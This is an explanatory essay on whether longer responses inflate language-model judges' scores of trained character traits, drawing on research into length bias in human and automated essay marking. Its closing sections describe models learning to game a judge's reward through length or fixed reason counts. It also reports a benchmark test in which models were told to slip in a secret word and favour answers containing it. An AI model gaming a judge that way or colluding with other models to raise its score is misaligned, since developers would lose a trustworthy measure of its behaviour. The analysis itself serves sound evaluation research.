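# Response length and substance in judged scores of model character

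## What is a judged score of character, and where does length enter it?

Character training is fine-tuning meant to change a language model's traits and values, as opposed to its skills. A developer who wants an assistant to be candid, caring or reflective writes a description of the trait, trains the model to match it, and checks whether the model's responses show more of the trait than before. People can do the checking, but there are often thousands of responses, so developers usually use a second language model, called the judge. The judge either gives a response a number for the trait (the trait score) or picks which of two responses shows more of it. Developers take a rise in the score after training as evidence that the training worked.

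But a longer response gives the judge more text in which to find evidence of character. If training also makes a model write more, some of the rise in its score may come from the extra words rather than from a change in character.

### How a model gets its character

Anthropic and OpenAI both train character into their assistants, but neither has disclosed the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*, with code, data and trained models. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a "flourishing" one that speaks hard truths and puts humanity's good first.

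Each character begins as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous character includes the line "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next stage is preference training, in which a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It receives the constitution, with an instruction to embody it, and answers a large set of prompts, about 500 of them written for that constitution. The student model, which is not given the constitution at this stage, answers the same prompts. An algorithm called direct preference optimization then adjusts the student to make the teacher's answers more probable and its own original answers less probable. The student can learn any consistent difference between the two sets of answers, including length. Maiya and colleagues describe no step that matches the two sets for length.

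In the last stage, the student answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each (including a letter to an earlier version of itself, a diary entry and an encyclopedia-style biography) and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The developers then train it on these 12,000 transcripts. Six of the ten prompts ask for a long or detailed text. Training on these texts might make the student's ordinary answers longer or more detailed too, but the paper doesn't measure whether it does. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the paper, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that imprinting a character is easy, and that the hard part is keeping the data close to what the developer intends.

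### How a judge scores it

Judges work in three formats. In a direct rating, the judge sees one response and returns a number. For example, it might be asked "From 0 to 100, how reflective is this response?" and return 70. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) uses such a scale, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a separate rubric for each trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) puts two opposite trait words at 0 and 100 and uses the scores only to sort responses coarsely, keeping those below 30 or at 70 and above and discarding the rest.

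In a paired choice, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and answers a question such as "Which of these is more reflective?" with 1, 2, or 0 for a tie. A single choice doesn't show how large the difference is, but a statistical model can estimate it from the wins and losses over many choices, producing ratings like Elo ratings in chess.

A checklist breaks the trait into yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the share answered yes. One item for reflectiveness might be "The response names a reason against its own advice." This criterion is presence-based, meaning that a response meets it by containing something, so each added sentence is another chance to meet it. For this reason, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested its own rubric scores for sensitivity to length.

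Two traits matter most in what follows. Reflectiveness is how much a response weighs considerations, doubts and its own assumptions before it concludes. Value-grounding is how much a response bases its advice or choice on identifiable values. Few evaluators use these exact words. *Open Character Training* lists "reflective", "contemplative", "nuanced" and "ethical" as separate single-word traits. Other constitutions favour the response that "considers impacts on all potentially affected parties" or analyses things "from many angles".

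The wording of a criterion determines how length can affect the score. If the criterion rewards considering the people affected, a model can cover more of them by writing another paragraph. Length is less likely to help under a criterion that favors "actual caring rather than performative concern", where an extra paragraph of sympathy may count against the response. The constitution for the nonchalant character calls for concise replies, so a longer answer is worse by that standard.

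### Two answers to one dilemma

An invented case shows the difficulty. A woman finds out that a colleague and friend, whose child is ill, has been claiming hours he didn't work. She asks a model whether to report him. A short answer, of 80 words, could be this:

> I would talk to him before reporting anything. You owe your employer honesty, but you also owe a friend the chance to put things right, and you don't yet know whether your manager has agreed to these hours. I may be wrong about his reasons, so I would first ask about them and listen. Then I would tell him what you saw and give him until Friday to raise it himself. If he refuses, I would report it, because other people are covering his shifts.

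A longer answer, of 240 words, opens with the same 80 and goes on:

> Your own position is at risk, since someone may later ask why you stayed silent, so it would help to keep a private dated note of what you saw. He may also qualify for paid carer's leave, which would remove the reason for the false hours. The personnel office can explain the current rules without hearing his name.
>
> This is a hard situation, and there are many sides to weigh. On one side stands honesty towards your employer; on the other stands loyalty to a friend. Both values are important, and you should dismiss neither. It is also worth remembering that you may not have the full picture, so it would be wise to hear him out before you judge. In the end, a direct and respectful conversation is the best first step, and a report should come only if that conversation fails. Whatever you decide, try to act in a way that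 honours both honesty and friendship.

The first added paragraph, 60 words long, introduces a risk to the woman herself and a way out that were missing from the short answer. It is substance because it contributes to the trait being judged. The remaining 100 words are padding because they repeat earlier points, although they sound more reflective than anything before them.

A strict checklist works fairly well here. The 60 new words earn credit under items such as "names a risk to the person asking", and the last paragraph earns nothing because its points have already been ticked. An item for *avoiding* something could even count against the long answer. For example, one published constitution favours a response that "avoids adopting 'middle' views simply to appear balanced". A direct rating has no such items, so the judge has to decide without them how much "there are many sides to weigh"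 is worth. In a paired choice, the long answer probably wins, and the win counts the same whichever words led the judge to choose it.

The judge gives the short answer 60 for reflectiveness and the long one 75 (these numbers are also invented). Someone deletes the final 100 words of the long answer, and the judge gives the remaining 140-word answer 70. So 10 of the 15 extra points came from substance and 5 from padding. A developer who has only the two scores and the two lengths can't recover that split, but can compute a length slope, the change in score per additional word. Here the slope is 15 points over 160 words, or about 0.09 points a word. That matches neither the useful words, which added about 0.17 points each, nor the padding, which added 0.05.

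If training raises both a model's trait score and the length of its responses, we can again ask how much of the gain in score comes from substance. The equal-length effect is the difference in score that remains when we compare the old and new models on responses of the same length. In the example, though, holding length fixed would remove the 60 useful words along with the 100 useless ones. Whether that is right depends on whether writing more is part of being reflective or only accompanies it.

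### What the published evaluations do about length

*Open Character Training* uses a judge in two places. In the first, the researchers give a model two trait words, tell it to adopt one without revealing which, and have it answer a user's prompt. GLM 4.5 Air then decides which trait the answer shows. From 25,000 such judgments, the researchers calculate an Elo rating for each of 144 traits, before and after training. The traits include "verbose", "concise" and "elaborate" as well as "reflective", so the method could detect a new preference for long answers, although the rating for "verbose" does not measure word count. A judge choosing between "reflective" and "blunt" could also easily use length as a clue.

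In the second use, the judge chooses which of two responses is more coherent, given the character it should have. The trained Llama model won 89% of these comparisons against the same model with the constitution in its prompt, the Qwen model 93%, and the Gemma model 57%. Maiya and colleagues kept only the verdicts that didn't change when they swapped the order of the responses.

GLM 4.5 Air is the judge in both tests and also the teacher whose answers the models were trained to imitate. The paper concedes that its model-based evaluations "may introduce bias and circularity" and recommends human raters and a second judge. Neither the main text nor the appendices report response length, and no analysis controls for it.

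The appendices print sample answers from the Llama model before and after training, and training lengthens some and shortens others. Asked how to convince a doctor that an MRI is unnecessary, the original model refuses in ten words, while the flourishing version writes about 170. Told that a grandfather is dying, the original gives seven numbered pieces of advice in about 350 words, while the loving version answers in about 80. One example per character can't establish an average, but these examples show that character training doesn't always add words. A length effect could therefore hide a real gain as well as inflate one.

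*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) is a method for scoring models on traits about which reasonable judges disagree. A group of models responds to a set of scenarios, and the same models judge one another's responses in pairs. The judge writes a reflection on each response in light of a constitution, then picks one of the two or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and if its preference flips with the order, the pair counts as a tie. From these choices the researchers estimate a table *T* of how much each judge trusts each model, and they look for scores *t* that satisfy *t* = *tT*. A model's score is thus the average trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the models that give it.

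The equation has exactly one solution once the scores have to add up to one, so the weighting isn't mathematically circular, although Chang and colleagues note that it "may appear circular". The practical worry is that it assumes a model that shows a trait well also judges it well, and the researchers grant that this probably depends on the trait. If models that write long responses also prefer long responses, they would favor one another, score higher, and gain weight as judges. The researchers tested an artificial version of this by telling some models to slip a secret word into their answers and to prefer answers containing it. The more such models they added, the higher those models scored, while the ratings of the others relative to one another barely moved. Length needs no secret agreement to act as a signal, because the judge can see how long a response is even though it doesn't know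 who wrote it.

The paper tests judges for two faults. One is a preference for whichever response comes first or last. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first response in both orders in 42% of pairs, and in 24% when it wrote reflections before choosing. The other is circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always chose the longer response would show neither fault. The paper does not test whether judges prefer longer responses, limit length in its instruction to the responding models, or report response lengths, even in the appendices.

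On the loving constitution from *Open Character Training*, EigenBench scored the original Llama model at 1426 and the trained one at 1573, which gives the trained model about 2.3 times the original's share of the judges' trust. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 conference paper, then used the method to score eleven trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on all eleven constitutions. Training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution by 156 points on average. It also changed scores on other constitutions. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the constitution for a malicious assistant, more than the model trained to be malicious (115). The smallest intended gain, 15 points, was for "goodness", the constitution closest to reflectiveness and value-grounding, which the paper attributes to the original model already being near its ceiling there. The paper discusses whether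 badly behaved models can judge reliably, but it too neither reports nor controls for length, so these figures can't show how many of the 156 points a change in length could account for.

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of steering a model's personality, identifies "evaluation circularity" as a risk and, in response, reports an average correlation of 0.91 between its judge and three human experts. Chang and colleagues had seven people, some of them authors, make the same comparisons as the models, and found that the models differed from the people about as much as the people differed from one another. Such agreement is good evidence against quirks peculiar to the judge, but much weaker evidence that length doesn't affect the scores, because the people may be rewarding length too.

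## How much did length drive the marks that people gave to essays?

Since the 1960s, exam researchers have measured how closely human marks follow length, mostly on short essays for school or college entrance. Longer essays usually get higher marks, often by a wide margin, and researchers still disagree about whether those essays deserve them.

Some early figures come from Project Essay Grade, which began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and tried to predict teachers' marks by computer. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the first trial, in which at least four teachers marked each of 272 essays by American high-school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 surface features, including commas, spelling errors and average word length. Page called each feature a "prox" because it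 approximates something a marker cares about but a computer can't measure directly.

Together, the 30 features had a correlation of .71 with the teachers' marks. Word count alone had a correlation of only .32, well below the .51 for average word length. Page then had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits. The same counts predicted creativity (.66, after a correction for the number of features) almost as well as style (.69), and better than organization (.55). None of the 30 features measures originality, so surface counts can predict the marks for a trait without measuring the trait itself.

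### The SAT essay, and what a correlation means

The College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT in March 2005. Les Perelman of MIT looked at the scored samples that the Board made public. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he could guess a sample's score from its length "even from across a room". He told a reporter that anyone who graded the essays by length alone would be "right over 90 percent of the time".

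Three College Board researchers, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, then checked this in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, using a sample of 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new test. Two trained raters had marked each essay on a six-point scale, and the two marks added up to a score from 2 to 12. The average essay had 290 words and scored 7.1. The correlation between word count and score was .62 overall and ranged from .57 to .68 across the six essay questions.

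A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), with a minus sign if one falls as the other rises. If we guess each essay's score knowing nothing about the essay, our best guess is the average score, and the variance is the average squared error of that guess. If we know each essay's length, we can guess from the line that best fits scores to lengths, which reduces the average squared error by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. Length alone removes about 10% of the variance for Page's essays (.32 × .32) and 39% for the SAT essays.

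Knowing an essay's length improves the prediction of its score less than the 39% figure suggests. The typical error on an SAT essay falls from about 1.7 points to about 1.4, on a scale from 2 to 12. The figures also imply that the predicted score rises by about 1.3 points per 100 words. The 39% describes how well length predicts scores, and doesn't mean that length caused 39% of anybody's score.

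It is also far too low to match Perelman's 90%. Both sets of figures could still be accurate, because his samples included those used to train raters, and trainers have good reason to pick clear examples of each mark. In the larger sample, one essay of 220 words scored 11 and another of 329 words scored a perfect 12.

Kobrin and her colleagues also checked a rumor among students that reaching the second page of the answer sheet raises the score. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4, and the rest averaged 5.3. Most of that difference came from word count, but after adjusting for it the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Raters may have responded to how long an essay looked, for example because of large handwriting. But when a second person recounted the words in a tenth of the essays, 6% of the counts differed by more than 50 words, so the remaining gap may partly reflect real differences in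 length that the adjustment missed.

### Does the link depend on the time allowed?

Perelman later argued, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, that the short time limit produces most of the link between length and score. He combines results from College Board reports, a 2010 study by Milo Beckman, and his own tests at MIT. Length accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. He also cites a 1990 study by Norton of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, where the figure was 1.7%. The equivalent correlations are .63 to .77 for the 25-minute essays and .13 for the essays in Norton's study.

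His explanation is that students can show little except how much they can write unless they have more than 25 minutes or already know something about the topic. If he is right, the strong link comes from an unusual kind of test, and nobody should expect it in ordinary writing.

The pattern is striking, but the figures differ in students, topics and markers as well as in the time allowed. Norton's students also knew their subject and had a word limit, and a limit by itself weakens the correlation because it leaves less variation in length. The longer essays may also have deserved their higher marks, if length is relevant to quality up to a point and irrelevant after it. If a good argument needs, say, 300 words, many students won't reach 300 in 25 minutes, and those who do will have better essays. In 72 hours nearly everyone will reach it, and any further words will matter much less.

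An experiment on time limits gives Perelman's claim little support, although it doesn't test the claim directly. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, Powers and Fowles (1997) had about 300 prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays scored 0.9 points higher on a 2–12 scale, but their scores didn't agree more closely with other signs of writing ability, as they should have if the extra time had made them a better measure of writing. The correlation with grades in courses that required writing was .30 for the 40-minute essays and .32 for the 60-minute ones. The correlation with a sample of the student's coursework was .12 and .19, a difference well within chance. However, the paper doesn't report word counts, and 20 extra minutes is a small change compared with 72 hours.

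### Separate marks for separate traits

All the scores so far were overall marks. Length might influence raters less if they had to mark one quality at a time. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) tried this in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, using 930 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Trained raters gave each essay separate marks for development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). The essays also had overall marks from the original test.

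The overall marks had a correlation of about .90 with length, so length accounted for about 80% of their variance. Among the separate marks, development had the highest correlation with length (.88) and mechanics had the lowest (.60 on one essay question and .67 on the other). The correlation for grammar was about .75.

The separate marks also agreed closely, but much of that agreement disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. On the first question, the correlation between development and vocabulary fell from .85 to .35. Different people marked these two qualities for most of the essays, so a single rater's general impression can't explain the .85. Either both groups of raters responded to length, or students who write more also write better in several ways. In the second case, controlling for length also removes some real differences in skill.

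Two features of the study probably raised its correlations. The researchers deliberately included many very weak and very strong essays, and a wider range of quality usually raises a correlation. They also told raters to give any essay under about 90 words the lowest mark on all six qualities. That rule didn't apply to the overall marks, so it can't explain the .90, but it may partly explain why even spelling and punctuation seemed to improve with length.

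### Length beyond language proficiency

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, asked whether longer essays get higher marks only because better students write them. They used data on 2,722 eleventh-year students in Germany and Switzerland who were learning English as a foreign language. The students had 30 minutes to argue for or against the claim that a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. They were told to give arguments and counter-arguments and to use as much of the time as possible.

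This produced 2,389 usable essays, averaging 311 words. Two experienced raters from ETS, which runs the TOEFL, marked each essay from 0 to 5. Fleckenstein and colleagues estimated students' English proficiency from their school grade in English, reading comprehension, listening comprehension, and their own view of how well they wrote in English.

More proficient students wrote more, but the correlation was only .36, or 13% of the variance. The researchers then predicted the marks in three ways, each time also allowing for country, gender, general cognitive ability and time of year. The predictions accounted for 38% of the variance in marks with proficiency but not length, 40% with length but not proficiency, and 62% with both. Length therefore added 24 percentage points beyond proficiency, and proficiency added 22 beyond length.

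In the last of these analyses, the coefficient for length was .41. Of two students with the same estimated proficiency, one who wrote 82 more words (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 points higher on the scale from 0 to 5. Before the researchers allowed for proficiency, the coefficient was .59, so proficiency accounts for roughly a third of the apparent effect of length.

Fleckenstein and colleagues lean towards reading the rest as bias, but they acknowledge that their measure of proficiency was incomplete. None of its four components is a test of writing. A student may understand English well but have few ideas about teachers, or have plenty of ideas but average grades. If students with more to say wrote longer essays, and raters rewarded what they said, length would still predict marks after the adjustment. The 24 points therefore include any bias, plus whatever writing skill the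 four components missed.

### When trainee teachers marked the same essays

The second study was an experiment with 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany, who had never rated essays of this kind. Fleckenstein and colleagues selected 45 essays from the first study, all with marks that both ETS raters had agreed on. They chose five for each combination of three marks (2, 3 or 4) and three lengths. The short essays had up to 261 words and the long ones at least 319. Each trainee marked nine essays, one from each combination, using the ETS raters' rubric.

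On average, the trainees gave the short essays higher marks than the long ones. The short and long essays had the same expert marks by design, so a trainee who weighed length exactly as the experts did should have given them the same marks.

| Expert mark | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
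| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees broadly agreed with the experts about which essays were better, and essay quality affected their marks much more than length did. The difference in marks between short and long essays was clearest among weak essays. There was no reliable difference among essays that the experts gave a 3.

When the experts had given a long essay and a short essay the same mark, the trainees tended to mark the long one lower. This does not necessarily mean that the trainees were biased against length, because the first study suggests that the experts' marks may include credit for it. If they do, a long essay with a mark of 2 has to be weaker in other respects than a short essay with the same mark, and a reader who ignored length completely would also mark the long one lower.

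The size of the difference is compatible with this. In the first study, marks were about 0.36 points higher per 100 extra words at equal proficiency. If that was entirely a reward for length, and the long essays in the experiment were about 115 words longer than the short ones, readers who ignored length would mark the long ones about 0.41 points lower, which is the difference in the bottom row of the table. The calculation is rough, and it doesn't explain why the weak essays show the largest difference.

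Fleckenstein and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits the weak essays better. Many teachers of English as a foreign language think of good writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a weak writer usually makes more of them in a longer text. The trainees may also have underestimated how hard it is to write a long essay in 30 minutes, since German students typically get about 90 minutes for an essay exam.

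The researchers doubt that the trainees were unbiased, because that would make beginners less biased than highly trained experts. They conclude that the experts are at least partly justified in rewarding length, and that teachers would do well to do the same. The argument is not strong. The same article cites two studies in which experienced raters' marks followed length slightly more closely than novices' marks did, and training can teach raters to agree with one another about length without making them right about it.

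The experiment shows that different groups of readers give length different weight, even when they use the same rubric, but we can't tell from it which group's weighting was right.

### Does length belong in the mark?

Kobrin and colleagues write that "a certain length is needed to effectively develop a point of view". Their raters were supposed to reward development, so on this view length is part of the construct, the quality the test is meant to measure. E-rater, an automated scoring system from ETS, is built on a similar assumption. It measures development by the average number of words in each part of an essay. Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff argued in 2009 that the system's measures match the categories of a rubric for teachers. Perelman replies that they offer no evidence for the match, and that unconnected sentences don't develop an idea, however many there are.

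The other side treats much of the effect as construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in marks that come from something other than the quality being tested. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed the research for ETS and considered length as a possible threat to the validity of written tests. In most of the studies it covered, the correlation between length and marks was between .50 and .70, so the SAT figure was typical.

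Some of the evidence favors the first side. If raters simply liked long essays, length would probably raise the marks for every quality about equally, but marks for development are more closely related to length than marks for spelling are. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary-school writing with an even sharper contrast, in which length correlated at .62 with marks for content and only .09 with marks for grammar and spelling. Developing a point takes words, whereas correct spelling doesn't. However, bias could produce the same pattern if length sways raters most on qualities that are hard to pin down, such as development, which leaves more room for a general impression than spelling does.

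In *Factors in Performance on Brief, Impromptu Essay Examinations*, Bonner, Breland and Kubota compared overall marks on short College Board essays with separate ratings of the essays' characteristics. The ratings that matched the overall marks most closely included those for organization, use of supporting material and noteworthy ideas, which raters ought to reward. But human readers gave these ratings too. In the TOEFL essays, ratings for organization and development had correlations of .80 or more with length, so the close match doesn't rule out that both the ratings and the overall marks follow length.

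The best evidence for the other side is the 24 points that length added beyond proficiency, with the weakness already described. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite two studies in which teachers gave longer texts higher grades. One of them varied length in three steps, along with the number of spelling errors. These results would be clear evidence of bias only if the longer texts contained no more ideas than the shorter ones.

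Correlations alone can't show how much length drove the marks, because at least three processes could produce them. A student with more to say may write more, and the rater may reward only what the student says. The rater may be impressed by the length itself. Or a fluent writer may produce more words and better sentences in the same half hour, without either causing the other. All three could easily operate together, and a correlation of .62 is compatible with almost any mixture of them. Statistical adjustment helps only to the extent that researchers can measure the alternatives. They most need to measure the quality of the writing, but they usually use human marks to do so.

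Powers therefore gives correlations a limited role. If length and marks are unrelated, length is probably not driving the marks, but if they are strongly related, only an experiment can show why. Kobrin and colleagues suggest writing essays on the same topic with the same examples, so that they differ only in length, and having raters mark them in the usual way. Choosing the extra words is difficult. If they add a reason, the longer essay has more substance and may deserve a higher mark. If they repeat earlier points, a higher mark would be evidence of bias, but a lower one might only mean that raters dislike repetition. The trainee experiment avoided this choice by using real essays, so its long and short essays differed in content as well as length.

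## How did essay scoring try to take length out of the mark?

Programs that score essays learn from human marks, so they also learn whatever weight those marks give to length. Developers usually check such a program by comparing its scores with a human rater's. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, note that a program using only length would agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with one another. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they add. ETS therefore needed a test that a program that counted only length would fail, and a scoring system that could pass it.

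### What does the system add to a word count?

In the added-variance test, researchers first predict the human marks from length alone and note how much of the variance this explains. Then they predict the marks from length and the system's scores together. The increase in explained variance is what the system contributes beyond length.

Suppose that length alone explains 40% of the variance in a set of marks (these numbers are invented). System A explains 42% on its own and system B explains 50%, so B looks only somewhat better. But A and length together explain 43%, while B and length together explain 55%. A therefore adds only 3 percentage points to what length explains, compared with 15 for B, so A does little more than count words.

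The first e-rater resembled system A. Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found in *Beyond Essay Length* that, for TOEFL essays, the 1999 version explained little of the variance in human marks beyond what length already predicted. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length. They attribute this to its greater use of topical content and of the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. They also found that human readers and the 2001 version showed the same differences between native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, even after controlling for length.

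Lee and colleagues later ran a similar check on the individual features of e-rater 2.0, using their TOEFL essays. They calculated how closely each feature followed the overall human mark, before and after removing the effect of length from both.

| Feature | Correlation with overall mark | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the vocabulary of top essays | .77 | .20 |
| Organization score | .69 | .11 |
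| Vocabulary level (rarity of the words) | .60 | .07 |
| Accuracy of spelling and punctuation | .50 | .30 |
| Different words as a share of all words | .36 | −.24 |
| Average word length | .13 | .38 |

Almost all of vocabulary level's apparent strength as a predictor overlaps with length. Average word length adds the most beyond length, though it looks useless on its own. Its contribution is still small, because length explains about 80% of the variance in these marks and the .38 is a correlation with only the part left over. Average word length adds less than 3 percentage points to the total variance explained.

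The test is strict in one way, because it credits length with everything that length and the system share. It is too lenient in another, because it measures what a developer has added, not how much length still affects the score. A system can add a lot beyond length and still give every long essay a bonus. In *Improving the Statistical Aspects of E-rater*, Feng, Dorans and Kaplan (2003) wanted researchers to go further and model the part of the marks unrelated to length.

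A developer who wanted to run this test on a trait score would need people to rate a sample of responses for, say, reflectiveness. The developer would then check how much better word count and the judge's score together predict those ratings than word count alone. Exam boards already have human marks that they treat as official, whereas a developer often has only the judge's scores. Human raters may also reward length.

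### Rates and caps in place of counts

A 400-word essay offers twice as many chances to misspell a word as a 200-word essay, so a raw count of errors depends heavily on length. Blood's *Automated Essay Scoring* describes E-rater 2.0 as partly a response to criticism of the first version's attention to length. The new version divides the number of errors in each of four categories (grammar, usage, mechanics and style) by the number of words.

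Many essays have no errors of a given kind, and a pile of zeros is awkward for the statistics. The program therefore adds one to each count before dividing:

rate = (errors + 1) / words

This means length still affects the rate slightly. An error-free essay of 200 words gets a rate of 0.005 and one of 400 words gets 0.0025, so the longer essay looks more accurate. Attali and Burstein point out this difference themselves.

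Dividing by length doesn't always make a measure independent of length, either. The share of different words in an essay is already divided by the essay's length, but in the table its correlation with the marks changes sign once length is controlled for. Essays with more varied wording tended to get higher marks overall, but lower marks than other essays of the same length.

E-rater caps the credit an essay can get for organization. It checks for an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion, and takes off credit for whatever is missing. A fourth main point adds no credit. Development, measured as the average length of the essay's parts, has no cap. These two features had the highest weights in most of the scoring models that Attali and Burstein built. Perelman cites a 2008 study by two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, who found both features so closely tied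 to word count that they could use word count instead.

A developer can also change the weights. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, weighted the features equally instead of using the weights that best predict human marks. The new scores were just as reliable and correlated significantly less with length, so some of the original weight on length was not making the scores more reliable.

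None of this removed length from the final score. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite a 2010 study by Enright and Quinlan in which length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater's scores. They cite a figure of 85% for IntelliMetric, a rival system. Some of that association is legitimate if better writers write more, but it is high for a system whose designers had tried to make its features independent of length.

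For a trait score, the equivalent of an error rate would be the number of relevant considerations per 100 words, which requires a judge that can count them reliably. If a checklist credits four considerations in the 80-word answer to the dilemma about the colleague's false hours and six in the 240-word one, the rate falls from 5 to 2.5. Cutting the 100 words of padding from the longer answer raises its rate only to 4.3, so the 60 useful words it adds still lower the rate. A rate makes sense for errors because every word is a chance to make one, but nobody expects every word to add a consideration. A model trained to raise the rate would learn to write very short answers. A cap on credited reasons has a similar weakness, because a model trained with a cap of three will learn to give three reasons for everything.

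### Scoring by resemblance to marked essays

Another approach compares the words in a new essay with the words in essays that people have already marked. E-rater 2.0 builds a profile of the vocabulary at each of six mark levels, giving more weight to words that are frequent at that level and less to words that appear in many of the essays. It records which level the new essay most resembles and how closely it resembles the top level. On average, these two measures together made up only 15% of the score's weighting. As the table shows, resemblance to the top essays also largely reflected length.

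Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, tried the idea with neural networks, which learn their own features from the text. They first examined how much existing networks relied on length. ASAP, the standard dataset for this research, contains American school essays on eight questions, and its marks have an average correlation of .70 with length. In their second dataset, of TOEFL essays, the correlation is .59.

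Jeon and Strube built a very simple network that reads an essay word by word and produces a set of numbers at each word. Earlier systems commonly averaged these numbers over the essay, which hides how many words it had. They instead divided the total by the average essay length for the question, so a short essay ends up with smaller numbers and its length is easy for the network to detect. On ASAP, this one change raised agreement with human marks from .736 to .766, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two much more complex networks had reached .764.

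On the TOEFL essays, the change didn't help. The simple network gave the right mark level to 64.0% of essays with the change and 64.2% without it, while one of the elaborate networks reached 66.7%. The change helped only on ASAP, where marks follow length more closely. A high score on ASAP is therefore weak evidence that a network measures anything besides length. Jeon and Strube say only that the elaborate networks might have relied on length, and these results don't prove that they did.

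They then added a measure of content. They sorted the marked essays into low, middle and high groups, and calculated how far the new essay's words were from each group's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of the group's words that are the word x, q(x) is that word's share of the new essay, and the sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The three divergences go into the network along with its other numbers.

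This raised agreement on ASAP to .772 and accuracy on the TOEFL essays to 66.9%. Using XLNet, a large pretrained language model, instead of the simple network gave .786 and 72.8%. The gains on ASAP came mainly from two open-ended questions that gave students no text to work from.

The new scores match human marks better, but that doesn't show they depend less on length. A system can match human marks better by using length more skilfully, and Jeon and Strube don't report how closely the new scores follow length. The divergence probably varies with length too, since a short essay leaves out many of the words that a whole group of essays contains.

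Applied to character, the method would need reference answers to the same question that people had rated for reflectiveness, with similar lengths across the rating levels. Otherwise, answers would again score well partly for resembling long ones. The method suits exams, where thousands of students answer one question and good answers share a vocabulary, but two reflective answers to a dilemma may share few words, and a thoughtless one can easily include phrases such as "on the other hand". Automated scores may also depend little on meaning. Barkaoui and Woodworth describe an experiment by McGee in which changing the order of an essay's sentences, or the truth of its claims, left the score unchanged.

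### Finding the stock phrases

Some test-takers memorize sentences that fit any question, such as "In evaluating this claim, one must carefully examine the evidence on which it depends." Researchers at ETS call this shell language. It makes an essay longer without answering the question, so the added length clearly deserves no credit.

Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, tested a program that detects shell language. They ran it on more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, compared its results with the opinions of two scoring experts, and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to choose essays for a second marking, and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original marks. The second marks were lower than the first, which they attributed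 to leniency in the original marking.

This is somewhat reassuring about trained human raters. But a second marking can reveal the effect of stock phrases only if those phrases impress the second raters less than they impressed the first.

A developer could look for shell language by collecting a model's answers to many unrelated questions and marking the phrases that recur. In the long answer to the dilemma, this would catch "there are many sides to weigh", but it would miss padding that fits few other questions, such as the sentence that sets honesty towards an employer against loyalty to a friend, which only repeats an earlier point. It may also flag phrases that belong to the trait, because a candid model will often have reason to write that it may be wrong. And it may miss some stock phrases, because a model can reword them every time, unlike a student who has to memorize them in advance.

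### Limits on time and words

Exam boards can also control length before anyone starts writing. According to Perelman, American boards shortened essay time limits after the Second World War, and used a single question and a scoring rubric, to get raters to agree. If he is also right that short time limits produce the link between length and marks, the boards got some of that agreement by making length count for more in the marks.

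A word limit controls length more directly than extra time does. Perelman notes that most academic and professional writing has a stated length range, such as 250 to 300 words, and that in his experience the longer papers within a range are usually no better than the shorter ones. Lee and colleagues recommended repeating their study with untimed essays and a strict length requirement. They expected marks for separate qualities to differ more from one another if length could no longer influence all of them.

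A time limit isn't useful for a model, which can write in seconds what takes a student half an hour. A word limit is easy to put in the instructions, but the judge then sees how the model writes under a limit that most users never set. If training has changed the length of the model's responses when no limit is set, the word limit will hide that change.

### Writing for the marker

All these methods assume that writers aren't working against the scoring system, or at least not very effectively. A student writes one essay in a fixed time and sees the mark afterwards, if at all. A developer can have a model write thousands of responses, score each one, and adjust the model towards whatever scored highest. Even a small reward for length can then have a large effect, because each round of training pushes the model towards longer responses.

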